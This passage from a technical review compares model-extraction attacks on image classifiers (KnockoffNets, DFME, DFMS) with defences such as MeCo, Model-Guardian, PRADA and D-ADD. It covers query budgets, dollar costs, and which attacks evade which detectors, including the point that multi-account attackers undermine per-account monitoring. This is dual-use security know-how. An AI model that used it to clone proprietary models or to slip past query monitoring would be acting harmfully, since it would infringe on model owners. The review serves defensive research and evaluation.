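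The random disturbance harms DFME in two ways. The clone learns from answers to slightly different images than the ones DFME sent, and the gradient estimates become inaccurate because an image and its shifted copy are each disturbed differently. With DFME's step of 0.001, a change of only 0.01 in the measured disagreement shifts the estimated slope by 0.01 / 0.001 = 10.

DFMS never estimates the victim's gradient, so MeCo can harm it only by changing class names. Mei and colleagues' results fit this explanation.

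| Victim | DFME | DFME against MeCo | DFMS | DFMS against MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 80.0% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 87.5% | 70.2% | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 77.3% | 89.0% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.3% | 22.1% | 68.7% | 65.9% |
| Flowers-17 | 64.1% | 27.1% | 67.1% | 60.5% |

DFMS evaded MeCo perfectly on the two simplest victims, but its clone lost 8.5 points on CIFAR-10, so Mei and colleagues' conclusion that it evades MeCo perfectly is an exaggeration there. Wang and colleagues measured a similar loss of 7.8 points for DFMS on CIFAR-10 and a much larger one for DFME, whose clone's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 51.7%. The victim's own accuracy fell by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100.

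KnockoffNets doesn't need gradients either, and it queries the victim with real photographs, which MeCo disturbs least. In tests by Luan and colleagues, MeCo lowered the bird clone's accuracy only from 55.5% to 51.3% with soft labels and from 31.3% to 29.4% with hard labels. One of the lead researchers on these tests had also developed MeCo, which makes the poor result more credible.

The new defence, DNF, answers unfamiliar images from an early layer of the network, before the network has formed useful features. It cut the bird clone's accuracy to 15.3% with soft labels and 16.0% with hard labels. Against DFMS on CIFAR-10, DNF did no better than MeCo, and the clone reached 76.5%.

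### Cutting off accounts that send generated images

*Model-Guardian* detects generated images and alters the probabilities for each image it flags. After 50,000 queries, it also cuts off accounts whose queries have been mostly malicious.

To alter the probabilities, it adds the same number r to each and rescales them so that they add up to 1 again:

new probability = (p + r) / (1 + K · r)

where K is the number of classes. With three classes and r = 0.5, the cat picture's answer changes from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.466, 0.298 and 0.236. The order of the classes stays the same, so an honest customer whose image the detector flags by mistake still gets the right class name.

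The developers tested the defence against attackers who receive soft labels. On CIFAR-10, the clone's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 11.8% for DFME and from 91.2% to 13.0% for the soft-label version of DFMS. The victim's accuracy didn't change.

The cut-off provides most of the protection. With altered probabilities alone, the DFME clone reached 53.5%, but with the detector and cut-off alone it reached only 15.2%. The altered probabilities would have no effect on DFMS with hard labels, but the cut-off would still stop it.

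The undefended accuracies match those in the original attack papers to the decimal, including the disputed 45.6% for MAZE, so the developers probably copied them instead of running the attacks on their own victim. This makes the size of the improvement less certain, but the improvement is too large for the conclusion to change.

The detector also recognised 94% of batches made with Stable Diffusion, so it may catch attacks that use ready-made image generators. It would presumably also flag an honest customer who sends AI-generated pictures. KnockoffNets sends real photographs, which have no artefacts for this detector to find. The detector's developers suggest using another kind of detector instead against such attacks.

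### Judging an account's queries together

A single photograph of a teapot is weak evidence of an attack, but a long series of unrelated photographs from one account is more suspicious, so some defences keep a record for each account.

PRADA (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measures the distance from each new image to the nearest earlier image that the victim put in the same class. For honest customers, these distances should roughly follow a normal distribution. Attacks that create queries by shifting earlier images by a fixed step produce many identical distances. After 100 queries, PRADA starts scoring from 0 to 1 how well the distances fit a normal distribution, and it raises an alarm if the score is too low.

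PRADA detected JBDA's attack on a digit classifier after 120 queries, without false alarms. But with a strict threshold, it raised many false alarms on a harmless sequence of photographs taken as a car approached a road sign, because the distances between those images were also unusual.

KnockoffNets, DFME and DFMS don't build their queries by stepping away from earlier images, so PRADA largely misses them. In the Model-Guardian tests, PRADA flagged 32% of DFME's batches of 500 queries and 13% of DFMS's, but also 34% of legitimate users' batches. It flagged no batches of 50 because it waits for 100 queries. *Dagger* (2026) describes an independent test on graph neural networks, which classify items in a network of connections. In that test, PRADA first treated every query as legitimate. It later added noise to some labels, but the attack still worked about as well as without a defence.

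D-ADD, Mei and colleagues' own defence, doesn't compare an account's queries with each other. It compares them with the victim's training data:

1. Before the service opens, the owner passes the training images through the victim and records the features, the list of numbers that the last layer uses to choose a class. For each class, the owner stores the average features and how they vary together (the covariance).
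2. The service keeps the features of each account's latest queries, 16 or 32 in the main tests. It first fills this window with training images, so that new customers don't look suspicious.
3. It groups the queries in the window by predicted class and measures how far each group is from the stored data for that class.
4. It averages these distances, weighting each class by its number of queries. If the result is above a threshold, the account gets a random label.

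The measure in step 3 is the squared Fréchet distance:

distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2 (Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where μ₁ and Σ₁ are the average and covariance of the training features, and μ₂ and Σ₂ are those of the account's features. With a single feature, it is the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If a class has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and the account's images have 8 and 2, the distance is 3² + 1² = 10. If 12 of 16 queries belong to that class and the other four to a class with a distance of 2, the score is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.

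Comparing class by class protects honest customers who send only a few kinds of image. A customer who sends only pictures of cats would look unusual compared with the training data as a whole, but not compared with the training images of cats.

The longer version also moves each image's features part of the way towards the classes to which the victim assigns high probability. This makes honest users' images from a different source look less foreign but barely moves images that fit no class. The defence adds less than 5 milliseconds per query.

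Mei and colleagues compared four detectors on KnockoffNets' query images. The table shows how often each detector would rate a random sample from an attacker as more suspicious than one from an honest customer. Guessing would give 50%. The confidence detector rates an image as more suspicious when the victim's highest class probability is lower.

| Victim | Confidence | Energy | PRADA | D-ADD's detector |
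|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 99.5% | 63.0% | 100.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 59.9% | 71.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 90.5% | 41.8% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.8% | 77.2% | 85.5% | 98.8% |
| Flowers-17 | 84.4% | 87.6% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

Confidence and energy judge one image at a time, so D-ADD's advantage comes partly from seeing 16 or 32 images together.

With D-ADD in place, the clones were close to guessing in all 15 cases:

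| Victim | Guessing | KnockoffNets | DFME | DFMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 10.2% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 10% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Flowers-17 | 5.9% | 6.9% | 5.9% | 5.6% |

D-ADD works as well against hard labels as against soft ones, because it replaces the class name too. A clone can't learn anything from random labels, so the figures, which come from the team that built the defence, show that the detector caught nearly every query.

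Mei and colleagues write in both versions that the victim's accuracy falls by less than 0.1% at worst. This is right for the conference paper, where the largest loss is 0.09 points. In the longer version, the CIFAR-100 victim falls from 74.53% to 74.16%, a relative loss of 0.5%, and the MNIST victim loses 0.28 points. They probably kept the old sentence when they updated the results. The losses are small in both versions, but they measured them on the victim's own test images, which are the easiest legitimate queries for the detector to accept.

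### Informed attackers and unusual customers

Mei and colleagues also tested KnockoffNets with an attacker who knows how D-ADD works and has some images from the victim's collection. On the harder tasks, the attacker had less than a tenth as many of the victim's images as borrowed ones. The last column of the table gives results for a clone trained only on the victim's images.

| Victim | Genuine images | Clone without a defence | Clone against D-ADD | Clone from genuine images alone |
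|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 87.4% | 11.0% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 89.4% | 27.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 52.3% | 5.1% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 61.7% | 14.0% | 33.2% |

Mei and colleagues count the defence as robust if the attacker would have done better without the borrowed images. D-ADD passed this test on all five victims, though the test covers only one kind of informed attacker. D-ADD's protection weakened as the attacker had more genuine images. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's result rose from 12.4% with none to 27.5% with 5,000.

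Attackers who use many accounts threaten any defence that judges each account separately. Mei and colleagues expect D-ADD to suffer less than PRADA because D-ADD needs only a short history, but they didn't test this. *Model-Guardian* is also vulnerable, though its developers expect the altered probabilities to still hinder these attackers somewhat.

D-ADD also assumes that honest customers' images are generally closer to the training data than an attacker's. To test less typical customers, Mei and colleagues used digits from a different collection for the MNIST victim and larger photographs from another source for CIFAR-10. Even with these customers, a threshold that accepts 95% of honest batches wrongly accepts only 2% to 6% of the attackers' batches. The other 5% of honest batches would get random labels.

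## Query budgets and attacker assumptions compared

Mei and colleagues ran KnockoffNets, DFME and DFMS against the same undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, and all three copied it well, with normalised accuracies of 0.92× to 0.97×. The attacks' query budgets differ by a factor of hundreds, and each attack needs something that some attackers may not have.

### What each attack needs

| | KnockoffNets | DFME | DFMS |
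|---|---|---|---|
| Images | A large, varied collection | None | Photographs of other things, or shapes drawn by a program |
| Answer from the victim | Probabilities; class names are enough for some tasks | Precise probabilities for every class | Class name only |
| Knowledge of the task | None, though it helps in choosing images | Image size and, ideally, the scale of the pixel values | Image size and number of classes |
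| Pretrained weights | ImageNet weights in the main experiments | None | None |
| Query budget | 60,000 | 2 million (SVHN), 20 million (CIFAR-10) | 8.1 million (CIFAR-10), 10.1 million (CIFAR-100) |
| Normalised accuracy on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 | 0.98× with CIFAR-100 pictures, 0.70× with house numbers | 0.92× | 0.96× with 40 classes of photographs, 0.88× with drawn shapes |
| Training examples for the clone, counting repeats | 6 million | 14.3 million | Up to 28 million |

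The accuracies are for victims with about 95.5% test accuracy. The KnockoffNets figures come from Truong and colleagues, who copied the same victim with DFME and with existing images. Sanyal and colleagues trained their own ResNet-34 victim for DFMS.

None of the attacks requires knowing the victim's architecture. Truong and colleagues argue that an attacker can rely on general knowledge, such as the fact that convolutional networks suit photographs, as long as the clone is large enough for the task.

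Computing is a small part of what these attacks require. Atli and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited memory and processing power, but they trained a KnockoffNets clone in only about three days, and DFMS took five hours on CIFAR-10. KnockoffNets is slower mainly because it usually works with much larger images. DFMS uses the most training examples because Sanyal and colleagues trained the starting clone for 200 passes over 50,000 images. If both starting clones got 200 passes, they used 20 million examples in total, and the main stage added another 8 million.

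### The cost in money

The table converts the query budgets to dollars at $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, the price Orekondy and colleagues give for commercial services in 2019. The last column shows how long each attack would take if the service accepted ten queries a second, a limit invented for illustration.

| Attack and victim | Queries | Cost | Time at ten queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnockoffNets, all four main victims | 60,000 | $60 to $120 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
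| DFME, SVHN | 2 million | $2,000 to $4,000 | 2.3 days |
| DFMS, CIFAR-10 | 8.1 million | $8,100 to $16,200 | 9.4 days |
| DFMS, CIFAR-100 | 10.1 million | $10,100 to $20,200 | 11.7 days |
| DFME, CIFAR-10 | 20 million | $20,000 to $40,000 | 23 days |
| DFME, CIFAR-10 | 30 million | $30,000 to $60,000 | 35 days |

Prices may have changed since 2019, but a different flat price changes every row by the same proportion, so DFME's attack on CIFAR-10 would still cost 333 times as much as KnockoffNets with 60,000 queries. The cost at current prices is the number of queries divided by 1,000, multiplied by the price per 1,000 queries.

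In the last two rows, going from 20 to 30 million queries raised the DFME clone's accuracy by only 1.8 points. The extra 10 million queries would cost $10,000 to $20,000.

These sums are high for what the attacker gets. The CIFAR-10 victim learned from 50,000 labelled pictures, so DFME's 20 million queries cost 40 to 80 cents per training picture, and DFMS's queries cost 16 to 32 cents. An attacker who had the pictures without labels could pay people to label them for less than DFME costs if each label cost under 40 cents. KnockoffNets with 50,000 queries would cost 0.1 to 0.2 cents per training picture.

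Oliynyk and colleagues note that the price of the queries leaves out the cost of training the clone and finding a suitable architecture and settings. They also consider how to estimate the cost of building a victim model from scratch to be an open question. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether $20,000 is cheaper than building the model.

### Query limits and models on the attacker's device

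The cost of queries matters only if the service accepts that many. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey of deployed AI models in which the most common answer was that outsiders couldn't query the model at all. The second most common was that they could query it without limit, and some models allowed fewer than 1,000 queries or fewer than 100. A limit of 1,000 queries stops all three attacks at their published budgets.

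A service without a fixed query limit may still watch for suspicious customers. Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring and restricted access among the measures open to providers. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that data-free attacks don't currently look like a practical threat to complex tasks, given the number of queries needed and the lack of evidence that the attacks work on high-resolution images.

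Truong and colleagues point out that a model running on the attacker's own device usually has no query fees or query limits, so the only remaining limit is speed. At 100 images a second, DFME's 20 million queries would take 2.3 days and KnockoffNets' 60,000 would take ten minutes.

In that case DFME's large query budget is no longer a serious obstacle. But an attacker who can read the model file from the device has the exact parameters and doesn't need a clone. Functionality stealing on devices therefore matters mainly when the owner has encrypted the file or locked it inside the hardware.

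### Why published budgets don't line up

The budgets in the table come from papers that counted queries differently.

Truong and colleagues leave their tuning runs out of the DFME query budget. Just comparing five settings for the number of gradient directions took 70 million queries for the clones to reach 85% accuracy, which would cost $70,000 to $140,000. Sanyal and colleagues allowed 7.6 million queries for each value they tried in one test of the DFMS class-diversity coefficient, nearly as many as a full attack uses.

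KnockoffNets takes far fewer queries to tune than DFME or DFMS. When the attacker chooses images at random, the images don't depend on the clone, so the same 60,000 stored answers can train any number of clones with different settings. DFME and DFMS generate new images in every run, so changing a setting requires new queries.

An attacker also needs labelled images to tell which setting worked best. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting these images in the query budget if the victim labels them. Raj and Varma did this in their transformer experiments by setting aside a tenth of their 5,000 queries.

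Storing the answers instead of asking for them again can cut the query count a hundredfold. Orekondy and colleagues define the budget as the number of image-answer pairs in the transfer set, so training on a pair 100 times still counts as one query. The DFMS formula also counts each starting image once. If the attacker asked again on each of the 200 training passes, training the two starting clones would take 20 million queries instead of 100,000.

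Orekondy and colleagues fixed the number of queries for KnockoffNets in advance. Sanyal and colleagues trained the DFMS clone until it stopped improving or they had used the full budget of 8.1 million queries, so some of their results may have needed fewer.

An attacker using DFME must set the query budget before starting, because the method cuts the learning rate after 10%, 30% and 50% of the queries. Accuracy halfway through a 20-million-query run therefore can't be used as the accuracy of a 10-million-query attack, which would have made its cuts earlier.

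An attack's total query count can look low simply because the victim's training set is small. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest dividing the number of queries by the size of that training set, and they find that data-free attacks with millions of queries use at least 100 per training image. On CIFAR-10, DFMS uses 162 and DFME uses 400. DFME's attack on SVHN is an exception, at 27. KnockoffNets uses 2 to 10 on its four main victims.

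Query budgets can also be compared with the number of parameters in the victim model. A ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters, so DFME uses roughly one query per parameter and KnockoffNets roughly one for every 350.

### 60,000 queries or 6 million

Published query budgets conflict most clearly for KnockoffNets. Orekondy and colleagues used 60,000 queries in their main experiments, but Mei and colleagues write in the longer version of their paper on the D-ADD defence that the attack needs 6 million. At 6 million queries, KnockoffNets would cost $6,000 to $12,000, almost as much as DFMS.

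Their own experiments seem to need fewer. They list at most 60,000 borrowed images for any victim, and 50,000 for each of the CIFAR victims.

The figure of 6 million queries most likely comes from counting training examples as queries, since the original attack used each of its 60,000 stored answers 100 times.

An attacker could need 6 million queries if they queried the victim again on every training pass, which would make sense if they flipped or cropped the images differently each time and wanted a new answer for each version. But Mei and colleagues trained their clones for 50 passes, which gives 2.5 million queries for the CIFAR victims, 3 million for digits and clothing, and 0.8 million for flowers, none of which matches the 6 million figure. The figure could also be a mistake.

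The paper gives no source for the number and doesn't report how many queries each run used, so it can't settle the question. It is also unknown whether its KnockoffNets clones were trained on stored answers. The code is public, and rerunning it while counting the queries would answer both questions.

The same sentence gives a figure of 20 million queries for data-free attacks. This matches DFME on CIFAR-10 but is too high for the version of DFMS tested in the paper, which uses class names and which Sanyal and colleagues limited to 8 million queries. The earlier conference version of the paper gives neither number and says only that data-free attacks need more queries than KnockoffNets.

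For KnockoffNets, 60,000 queries is a better figure than 6 million. Atli and colleagues repeated the attack with 100,000 images and got similar accuracy on two of the original victim models, and several other teams used about 50,000. The 6 million figure supports Mei and colleagues' argument that an attacker would need thousands of accounts to get past their defence. That argument is much weaker if KnockoffNets needs a hundredth as many queries.

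### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend comparing two attacks only if both attackers know the same things about the victim's data, architecture and outputs. By this rule, the three attacks are not comparable in their original form. KnockoffNets uses unrelated real images. DFME and DFMS both count as data-free, but DFME receives probabilities from the victim, while DFMS receives only class labels. The table at the start of this section therefore lists what each attack requires and can't be used to rank them.

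For attacks that do share the same assumptions, the review recommends that researchers:

- use the same victim, or train a new one until it matches the accuracy of the earlier one
- test on the same images and leave the standard test set intact
- report the clone's agreement with the victim as well as its accuracy
- say whether the victim, the clone or any generator started from pretrained weights, and on which data
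- report how many queries the clone needed before it stopped improving, or before it matched an earlier attack, along with the maximum allowed.

Mei and colleagues met some of these conditions by testing each attack with the same victim, clone architecture and test images. But the query images, the victim's answers and probably the number of queries differed between attacks, and they don't say which clones started from pretrained weights.

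In the DFMS paper, Sanyal and colleagues compare KnockoffNets and DFMS under more similar conditions, listing CIFAR-10 results for both attacks with the same borrowed photographs, an AlexNet victim and a half-size AlexNet clone.

| Images available | KnockoffNets, with probabilities | DFMS, with class names only |
|---|---|---|
| 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 65.7% (0.80×) | 76.0% (0.92×) |
| 10 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 46.6% (0.56×) | 71.4% (0.86×) |
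| None (drawn shapes) | – | 65.7% (0.80×) |

DFMS did better than KnockoffNets with the same pictures and less informative answers. With drawn shapes, it matched the result KnockoffNets got with 40 classes of photographs. But the comparison does not hold the number of queries fixed. The two pools contain 20,000 and 5,000 pictures, so sending each picture once would cost at most $40, against at least $8,100 for DFMS at its full budget. The victims' accuracies differ slightly, at 82.50% and 82.52%, which suggests that the KnockoffNets results come from an earlier paper with its own victim.

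### The cheapest attack for four attackers

For an attacker who has related images, KnockoffNets is by far the cheapest attack if the victim returns probabilities. With CIFAR-100 images, it produced copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers that reached 0.89 to 0.98 times the victim's accuracy, using 50,000 queries that cost $50 to $100. DFMS did no better with images from 40 CIFAR-100 classes and cost about 160 times as much.

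For **an attacker with unrelated images**, KnockoffNets is still the cheapest attack if the collection is large and varied. ImageNet photographs produced a clone of the bird classifier at 0.89× for $60 to $120, although that clone also started from pretrained weights. With a small or uniform collection, KnockoffNets becomes unreliable, and DFMS can be worth its higher price. For example, DFMS gained 25 points with the ten unrelated classes in the table above. KnockoffNets costs less than 1% as much as DFMS, so a failed attempt with it adds almost nothing to the total cost.

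For an attacker with no images, DFME and DFMS with drawn shapes need a similar number of queries to produce a similar clone. On CIFAR-10, DFMS reached 0.88× the victim's accuracy with at most 8.1 million queries, and DFME needed 10 million to reach 85% accuracy, or 0.89×. DFMS has the advantage of needing only class names from the victim. The later attack DisGUIDE needs fewer queries than either, reaching 0.92× with 3.1 million soft-label queries, which cost $3,100 to $6,200.

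Few attackers have no images to query with, because anyone can download ImageNet. Data-free attacks matter when the victim model's images are unlike any in public collections, but none of these query budgets comes from an attack on such a model.

An attacker who sees only class names may be able to copy a classifier using photographs from other datasets if it has a few dozen distinct classes or fewer. Atli and colleagues copied a classifier of 43 traffic signs with 100,000 queries, which would cost $100 to $200, and their copy reached 0.93× the original's accuracy. Raj and Varma reached 0.97× on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 queries, or $5 to $10, by starting from a large pretrained transformer.

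When the attacker sees only the predicted class name and the victim has a hundred or more classes, each label gives too little information about images borrowed from other datasets. KnockoffNets clones of the 200- and 256-class victims fell to as low as 0.23× and 0.56× the victim's accuracy, respectively. DFMS reached 0.93× on CIFAR-100 at a cost of $10,100 to $20,200 when it had photographs related to the victim's training data, but only 0.55× at the same cost with synthetic images of shapes. DFME doesn't work for this attacker because it needs probabilities to estimate gradients.
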